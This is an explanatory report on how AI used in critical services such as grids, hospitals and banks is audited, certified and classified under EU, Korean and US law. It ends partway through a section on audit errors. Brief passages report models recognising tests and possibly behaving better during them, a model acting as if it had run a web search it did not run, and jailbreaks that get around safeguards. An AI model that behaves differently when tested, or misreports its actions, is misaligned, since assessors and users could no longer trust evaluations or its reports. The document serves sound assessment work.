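# Auditing and Certifying AI in Critical Services: Bodies, Laws and the Power to Decide

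## What audits, certificates and accreditation are

AI systems now help run electricity grids, hospitals, banks and transport. The people who depend on these services cannot judge for themselves whether the software is fit for the job, and often the companies that buy it cannot either. Engineers have used machine learning in critical infrastructure for many years, according to *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025). CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, issued this guidance with agencies from six other countries because connecting learned models, language models and AI agents to the equipment that controls physical processes raises harder safety questions than older statistical software did.

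Other industries, such as those making toys, radio transmitters and meat, faced the same difficulty long ago, and they usually had somebody check the product and sign the result. Most of the vocabulary of AI oversight comes from that practice. The standard dictionary is ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), from the two main international standards organisations. Its central term, conformity assessment, means demonstrating that something meets stated requirements. That can be a product, a process, a claim, a person or an organisation, and the demonstration can fail.

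A second vocabulary comes from AI researchers. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) uses "assessment" more loosely, for any effort, rigorous or informal, to determine the properties of an AI system or the company behind it. The two vocabularies mostly agree, but their differences can affect who counts as independent.

### A grid operator and its software

An invented case helps to keep the terms apart. A company runs the electricity grid of a region. When generation suddenly falls short of demand, it has very little time to cut off some customers on purpose; if it waits, the shortfall can spread and black out everybody. The company has bought an AI system that watches the state of the grid and recommends whom to disconnect, and when. Four parties have a stake in it:

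- The **frontier developer** trains the general-purpose model inside the system. It alone holds the model's weights (the numbers that fix its behaviour), knows what went into the training, and decides when a new version replaces the old one. It may have no idea that its model has anything to do with electricity.
- The **vendor** turns the model into a product. It writes the model's instructions, connects it to grid data, adds rules of its own (never list a hospital, say) and sells the result under its own name, which makes it the "provider" in EU terms. It reaches the model only through the developer's online interface.
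- The **grid operator** is the "deployer". It decides where the system sits in the control room, whether an engineer must approve each recommendation, and when to switch the thing off.
- The **customers** control nothing, though they are the ones who lose power.

Nobody controls this whole arrangement, and an assessor who visits only one of the companies will see only part of it. Brundage and colleagues conclude that, in this kind of supply chain, an audit of a downstream company such as the vendor is fully credible only if somebody has also audited the underlying frontier model. That may be too demanding as a general rule, because an assessor can learn a good deal by running the vendor's finished system on recorded grid disturbances, without involving the developer. But no such test shows whether next month's version of the model will behave the same way, so the assessor needs the developer's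 cooperation to find out.

### From a measurement to a permission

People use this field's six main terms interchangeably. To tell them apart, it helps to ask who acts, on what, and what statement results.

| Activity | Who acts | On what | What comes out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evaluation | Anyone with access | A property of a model, system or organisation | A measurement or description |
| Verification | Anyone with the evidence | One specific claim | A finding on whether the claim is true |
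| Audit | A qualified party | Records, technology, practices and claims | A reasoned conclusion about claims or compliance |
| Certification | A third party | A product, process, management system or person | A formal statement that it meets set requirements |
| Accreditation | An accreditation body | An assessor | A formal statement that the assessor is competent and impartial for a given kind of work |
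| Licensing | A public authority | An activity, product or organisation | Legal permission, which the authority can refuse or withdraw |

Suppose the vendor replays 500 past disturbances and counts how often its system would have cut off more customers than necessary. This is an evaluation, and it produces a number without a statement that the number is good enough. *ABC's of Conformity Assessment* (Carnahan and Phelps, 2018), a primer from the US standards agency NIST, explains that testing and inspection likewise produce evidence but do not include an attestation, a formal statement that something has met its requirements.

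Verification checks whether a claim about what has already happened is true. For example, a vendor might claim that its system never recommended disconnecting a hospital during the past year, and someone would check the logs. ISO/IEC distinguish this from validation, which concerns an intended future use and confirms only that the claim is plausible. The distinction matters here because a grid operator mainly wants to know how the system will behave next winter, and the logs can at best support a validation of claims about that.

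An audit is broader than either. Under the ISO/IEC definition, an auditor gathers information about an object and judges objectively how far it meets requirements set beforehand. Brundage and colleagues describe a systematic, evidence-based process in which a qualified party examines an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims. Their version focuses on the organisation and ends in a report whose conclusions outsiders can rely on. In the older ISO/IEC vocabulary, an audit is one way of collecting evidence that a certifier may later act on.

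Certification adds the formal statement. A certifier reviews the evidence and decides whether to issue a certificate with a defined scope, which buyers can misread. Carnahan and Phelps give the example of a coffee pot, where a standard for the electrical safety of the cord doesn't help someone worried about the heating element. The grid vendor could hold one certificate for its product, another for its management system (the policies and procedures by which it controls quality or risk) and a third for the skills of its chief engineer. All three would be genuine, but only the first would concern the software that picks which customers lose power. Certificates can also become outdated, so many schemes include surveillance, meaning repeated checks that the certificate still holds.

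ISO/IEC note that a statement of conformity, such as a certificate, conveys assurance but does not by itself provide a contractual or legal guarantee. Any further effect comes from a contract or a law. The US Federal Communications Commission (FCC), for example, requires a certificate for radio transmitters and approves private bodies to issue it. Those bodies must also take samples from suppliers or the market and report to the FCC every year. The Energy Star label for efficient appliances also relies on independent certifiers, but the programme is voluntary, so manufacturers can sell appliances without the label.

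A licence, by contrast, is permission to do something that would otherwise be unlawful. The authority that grants it may consider or require certificates and audits, but it makes the decision itself. Governments can license assessors as well as products, and some proposals would have them license private "independent verification organisations" that judge frontier developers.

### First, second and third parties

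How much weight a test carries can depend greatly on who ran it. ISO/IEC classify assessors by their relation to the object being assessed. A first party provides the object or is the object. A second party has a user's interest in the object, as a buyer does. A third party is independent of the provider and has no user's interest in the object.

In the grid case, the vendor's replay of 500 disturbances is first-party work. It stays first-party if the vendor hires a consultant to do the replay under its control, even though the consultant's name is on the report. A trial the grid operator runs before buying is second-party work, and a test by an outside laboratory with no stake in the sale is third-party work. The label depends on the tester's relation to the thing being tested, so the vendor is a second party when it tries out the developer's model before building on it and a first party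 when it tests its own product.

Government bodies can be classed as second or third parties. ISO/IEC list regulators that apply product laws on behalf of consumers as an example of second parties, reasoning that they represent users. Brundage and colleagues count the tests that the UK's AI Security Institute and its US counterpart run on new models as third-party assessment. Neither usage is wrong, but a reader who sees "third-party testing" in an AI company's publication cannot tell from the phrase whether a government or a private firm did the work, so it is safer to name the body.

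The kind of statement issued also depends on which party does the assessment. A first party can issue a declaration, which is effectively a signed promise. Only a third party can certify, and ISO/IEC have no term for a second party's attestation. A matrix in *Conformity assessment approaches*, from the American National Standards Institute (ANSI), shows that manufacturers may declare, test and inspect, and buyers may test, but neither may certify or accredit.

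Self-declaration can be used even when the stakes are high. Under the EU's AI Act, providers themselves assess AI for critical infrastructure, as *Conformity assessment procedures under the AI Act* (Jacobs, Kuch and colleagues, 2026) explains, so a European version of the grid vendor would check its own system. Carnahan and Phelps associate self-declaration with low consequences, but they also mention penalties for selling products that fail the requirements and ways of removing such products from the market.

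A third party can be independent without being impartial. ISO/IEC define independence as freedom from another's control or authority, and impartiality as objectivity about the outcome. For example, an outside laboratory that the vendor doesn't control may still lack objectivity because it hopes for the vendor's next contract.

### Who checks the checkers

A certificate from an unfamiliar organisation is only as reliable as that organisation, and accreditation addresses this problem. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) describes accreditation as assessing organisations to confirm that they can test, inspect or certify competently, impartially and consistently.

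In September 2025 UKAS, the UK's national accreditation service, was close to finishing its assessment of seven certifiers that want to certify companies' AI management systems against the international standard ISO/IEC 42001. This first group included BSI, LRQA and Schellman, and another twelve organisations were behind them in the process. UKAS staff were observing the certifiers at work in Britain, the United States, China and India. In this chain, the company has to meet ISO/IEC 42001, the certifier ISO/IEC 17021-1, and the accreditation body ISO/IEC 17011. CEN-CENELEC's *Artificial Intelligence* (2024), a technical report from the European standards organisations, divides the chain more finely, into five levels, to include rules on how certifiers should handle a particular field.

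Under the European Union's *Regulation (EC) No 765/2008* (2008), each member state appoints and monitors a single national accreditation body, which acts with authority derived from the state. The body must operate on a not-for-profit basis, and may not sell assessments or consultancy or own shares in an assessor. The people who decide on an accreditation must be different from those who examined the applicant. The body must also monitor the assessors it has accredited, and restrict, suspend or withdraw the accreditation of any that lose their competence or seriously breach their obligations. CEN-CENELEC call accreditation the "last level of public control", which is a fair description because private firms do most of the assessing. An EU state can also designate an assessor to work under a particular law, making that assessor a "notified body".

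The United States has no single body of this kind. ANSI lists several accreditation bodies, and according to its *Key organizations*, each regulator decides how strict an assessment to require and which bodies, if any, may carry it out. The workplace safety agency, OSHA, recognises and audits private laboratories itself. An accreditation logo therefore does not always indicate government backing. Under the ISO/IEC definition, an accreditation body's authority can also come from contracts or market acceptance.

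No world authority oversees accreditation bodies. Instead, they evaluate one another against ISO/IEC 17011, and a mutual recognition arrangement then lets a certificate from one country count in another. Since 1 January 2026, Global Accreditation Cooperation Incorporated (2026), a not-for-profit society registered in New Zealand, has done the work of two older bodies, ILAC and IAF. Carnahan and Phelps note that an accreditation body's own statement that it meets ISO/IEC 17011 is a first-party one. The chain of checks, which begins because a vendor's own word is not trusted, therefore ends with an accreditation body's declaration about itself, supported by peer evaluation.

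Most of this chain is still undeveloped for AI. The UK government counted more than 524 companies in the country's AI assurance market in 2024, and found that none of the existing certifications of skill in AI assurance came from a UKAS-accredited organisation. It judged the market too young to benefit fully from accreditation, partly because there are few standards to base accreditation on, and those are narrow. It also warned that certifying assessors' methods now might suggest a consensus that does not exist. Brundage and colleagues nevertheless want an accreditation programme for auditors of frontier developers, overseen by an "auditor of auditors" that could revoke an accreditation. The two disagree mostly about timing, but the government is also considering a broad market in services, while Brundage and colleagues are considering a handful of very large companies.

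Even in a complete chain, each body examines only the one below it, so UKAS assesses the certifier but never runs the grid software. A certifier can refuse the vendor a certificate, and an accreditation body can withdraw the certifier's accreditation, but neither can order the grid operator to switch the system off. Unless the operator decides to do so itself, that takes a public authority with legal power over the product or the operator. An operator who is shown a vendor's certificate should therefore ask what the assessor assessed, against what criteria, and who has the power to say no.

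## Which AI systems count as critical, and who draws the line

Under the EU's AI Act and South Korea's AI law, whether the grid software needs assessing depends mainly on what it is for. Under infrastructure laws, it depends on who runs the service. Under US frontier AI laws, it depends on who trained the model and how much computing power and money they used. Software in the same control room may therefore need assessing under some of these laws but not others.

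### Drawing the line by use

Annex III of the AI Act lists the uses that make a stand-alone AI system "high-risk", the Act's label for systems that must meet its main requirements. Point 2 of the list covers AI that its provider intends as a safety component in running critical digital infrastructure, road traffic, or the supply of water, gas, heating or electricity. It does not list hospitals, banks or railways, so it does not cover, for example, the software that processes a bank's payments. Point 5 does cover emergency triage and the credit scoring of individuals, and product laws cover parts of rail and aviation. The Annex III rules apply from 2 December 2027, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note on the timetable.

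Whether the grid vendor's system counts as critical depends almost entirely on the definition of "safety component", which EU legislators amended in July 2026. The law firm Osborne Clarke's *Amendments made to the AI Act by the Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026) gives the new text. A safety component is a part of a product or AI system "which fulfils a safety function for that product or AI system", or a part whose failure "endangers the health and safety of persons or property". The amendment added that a part fulfils a safety function if its "intended purpose is to prevent or mitigate risks to health and safety".

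"Intended purpose" is also a defined term. It means the use that the provider intends, as described in its instructions, sales material and technical documentation. So the company that would have to meet the high-risk requirements also writes the descriptions that determine whether they apply. The legislators intended this. In the preamble to the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026), which made the amendment, they explain that the provider determines the safety function, and that a system meant solely for performance optimisation, service efficiency, automation or convenience has none. They thought the old definition was too unclear for providers to apply and risked covering too many systems. A fair argument for this approach is that a provider needs to know its duties before it sells a system and cannot foresee everything a customer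 might do with it.

The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) would limit the provider's freedom by holding it to everything it says about its system, so ruling out high-risk uses in the terms of service would not help if the brochure promotes them. A customer, such as a grid operator, counts as the provider and takes on its duties if it changes a tool's purpose so that the tool becomes high-risk.

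The second half of the definition, about failure, does not mention purpose. Read alone, it could cover a tool that nobody sold as a safety device but whose errors put people in danger. The Commission's draft guidelines, published in May 2026 before the amended text became law, would largely rule out that reading. They would classify an infrastructure system as a safety component only if it performs one of six safety functions, including detecting dangerous situations, preventing or limiting physical harm, and supervising another safety system. Annex III also refers to systems "intended to be used" as safety components, which makes the provider's intention relevant. But the guidelines aren't binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle the question.

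The European Commission's draft also requires that the system directly protect the "physical integrity" of the infrastructure. This test is awkward for electricity. The Act's preamble gives two reasons for regulating infrastructure AI: large-scale danger to life and serious disruption of social and economic activity. A blackout can cause both without damaging any equipment.

The examples show how fine the line can be. AI that adjusts traffic lights is high-risk, while AI that only analyses traffic flow is not. A translation tool for transport control centres and drivers is high-risk. A tool that predicts maintenance needs on a gas pipeline is not, because the existing safety systems keep working without it. For electricity, the draft counts as high-risk a detector of anomalies in grid data that supports decisions on load distribution, grid stability or shutdown. But in the European Commission's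 online list of examples, a tool that warns the control room of an impending outage is not high-risk, because it "does not act on itself", the operator has other safeguards, and a mistaken warning does not cause an outage.

That last reason covers only false alarms. The more worrying error is a missed warning in a control room where staff have come to rely on the tool. The argument that the tool merely informs a human is also hard to reconcile with the draft's general rule that human involvement does not affect whether a use falls under Annex III. Two vendors with similar anomaly detectors could each find an example that supports the classification they prefer.

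### The exemption in Article 6(3)

A system whose use is on the Annex III list can still escape the label. Under Article 6(3), the provider may exempt it if it is meant for any one of these tasks:

- a narrow procedural task, such as sorting documents into categories or finding duplicates;
- improving the result of work that a person has already finished;
- detecting patterns in past decisions, or departures from them, without replacing or influencing the finished human assessment unless a person properly reviews it;
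- preparing for an assessment, for example by indexing or searching files.

A system that profiles people, meaning one that uses personal data to evaluate someone's health, behaviour, finances or the like, can never be exempt. Any other system is exempt if it meets just one of the conditions. As the European Commission reads the article, this requires no separate assessment of whether the system is dangerous, and an exempt system may still pose some risk.

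No authority approves the exemption beforehand. Before the system goes on sale, the provider writes down its reasoning and registers the system in an EU database, using a form that the July amendment shortened. The duties for high-risk systems then no longer apply to the provider or the deployer. A market surveillance authority can ask for the reasoning, evaluate the system itself and order the provider to make it comply. It can also fine a provider that misclassified a system to avoid the rules.

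The Commission wants the exemption read narrowly. Scoring or ranking inputs goes beyond a procedural task, and recommending a course of action in a particular case goes beyond preparation. A provider can't qualify by splitting one system into several modules that look harmless on their own, or into several cooperating agents, because the authorities would judge the combination. Osborne Clarke's *European Commission publishes draft AI Act guidelines on high-risk classification* (2026) warns that the exemption could be narrower than many providers anticipate.

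The exemption may hardly matter for infrastructure. Its four conditions suit software that handles paperwork about people, and the draft's one worked example on this point, a fire alarm controller in a data centre, meets none of them. An infrastructure vendor can more easily argue that its product isn't a safety component in the first place. That argument also leaves less of a record, because the draft requires documentation and registration only for systems that fall under Annex III and then claim the exemption.

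South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, also classifies AI by its use, but the test doesn't depend on whether the AI is a "safety component". The Act defines "high-impact AI" as AI that may significantly affect human life, physical safety or basic rights in listed fields, which include energy, drinking water, health care, transport and loan screening. The company again judges first whether its system qualifies, but it can ask the Minister of Science and ICT to confirm. An EU provider in doubt can ask the Commission's service desk or a market surveillance authority, but their answers have much less authority than the minister's.

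### Drawing the line by operator

Infrastructure laws begin by classifying organisations. The EU's cybersecurity directive, NIS2, does this mainly by sector and size. Broadly, large companies in fields such as energy, transport, banking and health are "essential entities". Under the more selective Critical Entities Resilience (CER) Directive, each member state names particular organisations as critical after considering how many people rely on the service, which other sectors depend on it and how bad an interruption would be. The resulting duties cover the organisation's overall security and resilience, whether or not it uses AI.

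US policy has long listed sixteen critical infrastructure sectors, among them energy, health care, financial services and transport. The list mainly determines which federal agency works with which industry. Being in one of these sectors does not by itself require a company to have its AI assessed.

The European use-based test rests partly on an operator-based one. In the European Commission's draft, a system falls under point 2 only if it is used by a critical entity, meaning an organisation that a member state has named under the CER Directive. This keeps small operators out, but vendors have to classify a product before putting it on the market, when they may not know who will buy it, and critical entities need not reveal their status. The Commission answers that vendors may choose to build to the high-risk standard anyway. Buyers can also demand this in the contract without saying why,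 though they have to think to ask. Under this test, identical software could be high-risk at one utility and unregulated at its neighbour across the border, although the Commission promises in the same draft that classification will have a uniform effect in every member state.

### Drawing the line by developer

US frontier AI laws apply to anyone who trains a model with more than a set amount of computing power, whatever the model is used for. They add duties for companies above a certain size.

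| Law or bill | Training compute | Money test for the larger tiers |
|---|---|---|
| California, SB 53 | More than 10²⁶ operations | Over $500 million in annual revenue |
| New York, RAISE Act | More than 10²⁶ operations | Over $500 million in annual revenue |
| Illinois, SB 315 | More than 10²⁶ operations | Over $500 million in annual revenue |
| FRONTIER Act bill, "large" developer | More than 10²⁶ operations | Over 36 months, more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in AI development spending |
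| FRONTIER Act bill, "very large" developer | More than 10²⁶ operations | Over 36 months, more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in AI development spending |

The compute figure is a hundred trillion trillion calculations, including those used in later fine-tuning. *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, a client alert from the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the Illinois law of July 2026 as largely modelled on the other two states' laws. In all three laws, a company's revenue includes that of its affiliates.

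The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a federal bill that Representative Obernolte introduced in July 2026, classifies companies differently from the states because it counts AI spending as well as revenue. A laboratory that has spent $3 billion on AI over three years and earned $100 million would be a large frontier developer under the bill, although it is below the states' revenue threshold. A company that earns $600 million a year and has spent $400 million on AI over three years would be large in Illinois but not under the bill. The bill has an upper tier for very large developers because they would face a different check. Licensed private organisations would assess their safeguards, while large developers would need an audit against their own safety plan.

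The main attraction of this approach is that a number is much harder to dispute than an intended purpose. Its weakness is that computing power is only a proxy for danger. Under the bill, an Under Secretary of Commerce would review the thresholds at least every two years and take account of gains in efficiency, but could only raise them. If better algorithms let a developer build an equally dangerous model with a tenth of the computing power, only Congress could lower the thresholds to cover it.

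### The definitions applied to four cases

| System | Which definition applies | Who makes the call | Who can overturn it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grid tool that recommends whom to disconnect | Probably point 2 of Annex III, if the operator is a named critical entity | The vendor, with the member state deciding the operator's status | The market surveillance authority |
| Load forecasting sold as "optimisation" | None in the EU, on the Commission's draft | The vendor | The market surveillance authority, if the facts contradict the sales material |
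| Triage assistant in an emergency department | Point 5 of Annex III, or the route for medical devices | The vendor | The market surveillance authority |
| One general-purpose model behind many utilities | US frontier laws, for the developer; Annex III, for each utility's system separately | Legislatures set the numbers and the developer applies them; each vendor classifies its own system | State attorneys general can sue over breaches; EU authorities can reclassify a system |

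**The grid tool** from the invented case probably counts as a safety component. Cutting off some customers prevents a wider blackout and protects generators, which a falling grid frequency can damage. Unlike the outage warning on the European Commission's list, the tool can cause harm directly, because an engineer who follows a wrong recommendation disconnects the wrong people. Having the engineer approve each recommendation doesn't change the classification. The exemption in Article 6(3) wouldn't apply either, because the tool ranks customers and recommends a specific action. The vendor's best argument would be that many grids have automatic relays that shed load without AI, since the Commission wants assessors to consider whether a backup could prevent the harm.

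Timing could matter more than any of this. *Critical Infrastructure Spotlight*, from the law firm McCann FitzGerald, explains that high-risk systems already in use before 2 December 2027 stay outside the Act unless their design changes significantly or public authorities use them. An operator that installs the tool in November 2027 could run it for years without meeting the high-risk duties. The vendor will want to argue that a new version of the underlying model is not a significant change in design.

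The load-forecasting tool predicts tomorrow's demand so that the operator can buy the right amount of power. The Commission's draft excludes almost exactly this product because other systems handle the core safety functions. The Commission's online list goes further by excluding a system that forecasts grid imbalances every fifteen minutes. According to the list, errors in that system could affect grid stability and even the electricity supply, but the link to harm is not direct.

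Suppose the operator then feeds the forecast into the tool that picks whom to disconnect. The forecast is now part of a safety decision, and "optimisation" no longer describes what it does. If the operator made the connection on its own initiative, it may have become the provider of a high-risk system without noticing. If the vendor's sales staff suggested it, the vendor has widened the intended purpose through its own material. An authority could act in either case, but it would first have to find out about the connection, and no register lists the tool. A Korean vendor would have to consider a broader question from the start: whether the tool could significantly affect life or safety, regardless of how it is marketed.

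The use-based test can work well when the list names the use directly, as it does for the **triage assistant**. Point 5(d) of Annex III covers systems that set priorities among emergency patients, so there is no need to decide whether the assistant is a safety component. The European Commission includes software that ranks people in an emergency department even if it makes no diagnosis. If the assistant qualifies as a medical device, it can instead be high-risk under the product laws, depending on whether the device already needs a third-party check. Software that schedules ordinary appointments or estimates recovery times for bed planning is not covered. A display that only gathers facts about casualties at an accident, such as their location and temperature, is on the list but can qualify for the exemption.

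The borderline case is an assistant that a hospital buys for scheduling and then uses to decide which waiting patients see a doctor first. The vendor's description of the assistant was accurate when the vendor wrote it. Here too, the hospital may have taken on the provider's duties, and a triage nurse is unlikely to know that.

All these definitions work worst when many services rely on the same model. Suppose twenty utilities use disconnection tools from different vendors, all built on one developer's model, and each tool has a 1% chance of giving a dangerous recommendation in a severe storm. If the errors were independent, the chance of five or more tools giving dangerous recommendations in the same storm would be about one in 730,000. If the errors all come from one flaw in the model, the chance could be as high as one in a hundred, and all twenty tools would fail together. An assessor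 who examined each tool separately would find the same 1% in both situations.

The AI Act classifies each vendor's system separately, and national authorities supervise these systems. The Commission's AI Office, which enforces the rules on general-purpose models, supervises a system instead only if the same company or group built both the system and the model it uses, with some exceptions. A model developer would become the provider of a high-risk system if it marketed a general-purpose product so broadly that the product's intended purpose included grid control. Selling access to a model that vendors then adapt doesn't obviously make the developer a provider of a high-risk system.

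US frontier laws cover the developer if it passes the thresholds, but they address a different kind of disaster. In both the Illinois law and the U.S. House of Representatives bill, a catastrophic risk means more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or over $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. The model must also have helped someone make or release a weapon of mass destruction (the bill adds cyber weapons), carried out a cyberattack or serious crime without meaningful human oversight, or evaded human control. Twenty control rooms acting in good faith on the same bad advice could easily cause that much damage without meeting any of these conditions. The AI Act's separate rules for general-purpose models come closest to covering such a case. They presume "systemic risk" for models trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the US figure, and the Act's preamble lists disruption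 of critical sectors as one such risk.

Operator-based laws regulate the utility, and each utility's supervisor sees only that utility. A member state could name the cloud or data centre company that hosts the model as a critical entity, because the EU's list of essential digital services includes both. The list does not name the supply of general-purpose models. EU financial law already has a rule for dependence on a shared supplier. Supervisors can designate a technology supplier as critical because so many banks rely on it, and then oversee it directly.

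## Testing an output, a model or a system, and auditing an organisation

When a law or a cautious buyer requires an assessment of the grid tool, someone has to tell the assessor whether to examine the tool's recommendations, the model inside it, the assembled system in the control room, or the companies that build and run it. An operator can learn fairly little about one of these from a good result for another.

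| Object | In the grid case | Evidence | What a good result supports | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Output | A recommendation to disconnect certain customers | Results on known inputs, compared with acceptable answers | This version rarely fails on inputs like these | How it handles other inputs, or what people do with the result |
| Model | The developer's general-purpose model | Benchmarks, attempts to break it, training data, sometimes its internal workings | Products that use it start with certain abilities and weaknesses | Whether a particular product is safe |
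| System | The model with the vendor's instructions, rules and data feeds, and the engineer's screen | Trials of the whole assembly, logs, deliberate faults | The assembly does its job in the conditions tried | Whether anybody will keep it in that condition |
| Organisation | The developer, the vendor or the grid operator | Records, interviews, incident reports, decisions traced from start to finish | The company finds problems, controls changes and follows its own rules | Whether any particular recommendation is right |

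An output test is easy to mistake for a test of the whole model or system because it has to run on one. If the vendor's tool handles 500 replayed disturbances well, the vendor has learned about those 500 recommendations and, with some statistics, about similar ones. To learn about the system, the vendor would also have to cut off a data feed, delay the model's answer and watch an engineer use the screen under pressure.

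### Where the layers come from

The idea of auditing at several levels and joining up the results comes from *Auditing large language models* (Mökander, Schuett and colleagues, 2023). Auditors were used to software with one job, such as screening job applicants, which they could check against the rules for that job. A language model can do thousands of jobs. But checking only the finished applications would leave out problems that are best fixed earlier, such as flaws in the training data. Mökander and colleagues therefore drew on three older practices (IT audits, the testing of computer models and product certification) and proposed three layers:

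- A governance audit examines the company that develops the model. The auditor reviews its management structures, puts together a documentary trail of how it built the model, and maps who is responsible for what. This takes access to premises, papers and staff.
- A model audit comes after the initial training and before release. It covers characteristics that carry over into many uses, such as performance, robustness, information security and truthfulness. The auditor needs the model and its training data, but not the company's internal records.
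- An application audit examines a product that uses the model. The auditor checks that its purpose is lawful and fits what the developer intended the model for, then studies its effects on people, both before launch and continuously afterwards. Ordinary user access is often enough.

Each audit is meant to provide information for the others. Suppose a model audit finds that the model makes errors with long tables. The application auditor would then check how many customers the grid vendor puts into one request. Logs from the control room would go back to the developer, and the governance auditor would check whether the developer uses them.

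Mökander and colleagues considered adding governance audits of the downstream companies that build on these models, but decided against it because those companies are so numerous and scattered. That is reasonable for chatbots and writing aids, but much less convincing for critical infrastructure, where public authorities already supervise the few operators.

*How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) makes a similar division for auditors who report to the developer's own board. Its model and governance levels resemble those in the earlier scheme, but its system level covers the developer's own defences: protection of the model's weights, control over who can use unreleased models, monitoring for abuse, and incident response. It leaves out the vendor's product. A developer that reports a "system-level audit" may therefore mean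 that somebody checked these defences, and a grid operator shouldn't read it as a test of anything in the control room.

Gomez and colleagues also note that findings about a model go out of date fastest, because people keep inventing new jailbreaks (prompts that get around its safeguards). These findings cost the most because they need scarce specialists. Findings about governance last longest, because reporting lines seldom change, and they cost the least. A company that wants to advertise an audit on its website therefore has a reason to choose a governance audit, even though it examines the software least directly.

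### What a clean test can prove

Suppose a bank tests its fraud software on 3,000 payments and finds no serious mistakes. If the true failure rate is *p*, the chance of this result is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰. That chance falls to 5%, the usual threshold, when *p* is about 0.001, so the bank can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below one in 1,000. Dividing three by the number of tests gives approximately the same limit.

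If the bank handles 100,000 payments a day, this bound still allows 100 serious mistakes a day. The real number may be zero, but the test cannot distinguish zero from 100. The bank would need 300,000 clean tests to lower the bound to one mistake a day, and about 110 million to lower it to one a year. If the grid vendor's 500 disturbances all went well, the bound would be about one failure in 170 disturbances.

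Drug safety specialists use the same rule for side effects that never appeared in a trial. *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals* warns that the absence of a side effect in trials does not mean the drug is free of it. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects* recommends asking how thoroughly the researchers looked for harm, as well as how many patients they studied and for how long. Both questions carry over to software, because the one-in-1,000 figure depends on four assumptions:

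- The tests are independent. If the grid vendor makes 3,000 test cases by taking 100 snapshots from each of 30 storms, the snapshots from one storm will tend to succeed or fail together. In the worst case the vendor has only 30 tests, and the bound rises to about one in ten.
- The tests are representative. Suppose 1% of the bank's live payments come through a new app and none of these were in the test set. The software could get all of them wrong, 1,000 a day, and still have passed.
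- The tester notices the failures. If reviewers catch only half of them, 3,000 tests are worth 1,500 and the bound doubles to one in 500.
- The software stays the same. After a new model version, a reworded instruction or a different filter, the 3,000 results describe a product that the bank no longer uses. They may still be informative if the change was small, but the formula no longer gives a number for the new product.

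In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026), OpenAI researchers measured how far conventional tests depart from real use by asking GPT-5.2 whether each transcript came from a test or from ordinary use. It classified at least 98.9% of the transcripts from each kind of conventional test as tests, but only 5.38% of real conversations. A model that can recognise a test could behave better during it, although recognising the test does not prove that it does.

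Williams and colleagues tried a more realistic method. They took real conversations with an older model, cut each one off before a reply, and had the new model write that reply. When the frequency of a type of prohibited content changed by a factor of at least 1.5 between models, the replays predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time, compared with 54% for OpenAI's usual collection of difficult prompts.

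The method's largest error for GPT-5.4 was still 21-fold. The model used its web browser as a calculator, while behaving as if it had run a search, 35.2 times per 100,000 conversations, against a forecast of 1.7. The main cause was a mismatch between the replay software and the live software, rather than a change in what users asked. Without such mismatches, the largest error in any category would have been about 2.5-fold. An assessor who replays grid disturbances on the vendor's test server should worry about the same kind of mismatch. The ChatGPT study also left out traffic through the developer's programming interface, which the grid vendor uses to reach the model.

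Realistic replays don't remove the problem of scale either. If a catastrophic failure occurs once in 10 million conversations, a million replays have just under a 10% chance of including it. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025), a paper by Anthropic researchers, describes a way to forecast rare failures from smaller tests. The researchers estimate how likely each question is to produce a harmful answer, even if the model usually refuses. They then fit a line to how the risk grows across the ten riskiest questions and extend it to a much larger number of questions. When they used 900 questions to forecast the worst case among 90,000, 86% of their misuse forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true risk.

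That is useful for a developer deciding whether to investigate further, but a factor of ten is a wide margin for a control room. The method also assumes that live questions come from the same population as the test questions, so it helps with rare failures but not with new kinds of input.

### The case for auditing the whole company

Brundage and colleagues think that auditors of frontier AI should treat the company as the main unit of analysis. Their argument has five steps:

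1. Harm depends on how a company's models, other software, hardware and management work together. Good controls can contain a risky model, and a well-behaved model can become dangerous when somebody gives it new tools. Theft of a model can do harm even if the company never released it.
2. Much of what matters is confidential and changes quickly.
3. Auditors easily drift towards whatever is easiest to examine, which may not be where the risk is.
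4. An auditor can therefore be right about a part and wrong about the company. Brundage and colleagues call this an "abstraction error".
5. To know whether the part was typical, the auditor has to look at the company as a whole. Audits of single parts are still worthwhile, provided the auditor relates the conclusions to the larger picture.

The step about interaction has good support from older industries. Engineers in aviation and nuclear power treat safety as a property of the machines and people as a whole. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) reports the same view about AI, that nobody can infer safety from a model's performance alone.

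The premises show that an assessor must understand what surrounds the tested part, but not that those surroundings are limited to the developer. For a government worried about stolen weights or an undisclosed training run, the developer as a whole is the right thing to examine. For a grid operator, the assessment needs to include the vendor and the control room, and much of the developer's business is irrelevant.

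### Four abstraction errors in the grid case

An auditor can pick an unrepresentative system, a problem Brundage and colleagues call "portfolio blindness". A developer runs many models, including cheap versions, previews for partners and variants for particular customers. Suppose an auditor examines the developer's flagship chatbot and finds it well controlled, but a grid vendor uses a smaller, faster model from the same company because load shedding has to happen quickly. The audit is correct, but it doesn't cover the model in the control room.

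"Configuration drift" means that the system changes after the audit, even if the model does not. Suppose the vendor's rule against disconnecting hospitals relies on a list of meter numbers, and the grid operator then replaces the meters with ones that have new numbers. The rule still runs without an error message, but it no longer matches any hospital. Because the model has not changed, repeating the model audit would not reveal the fault. Williams and colleagues found that rates of misbehaviour typically varied more during the life of one ChatGPT model than between successive models, and updates to the models' instructions may partly explain this.

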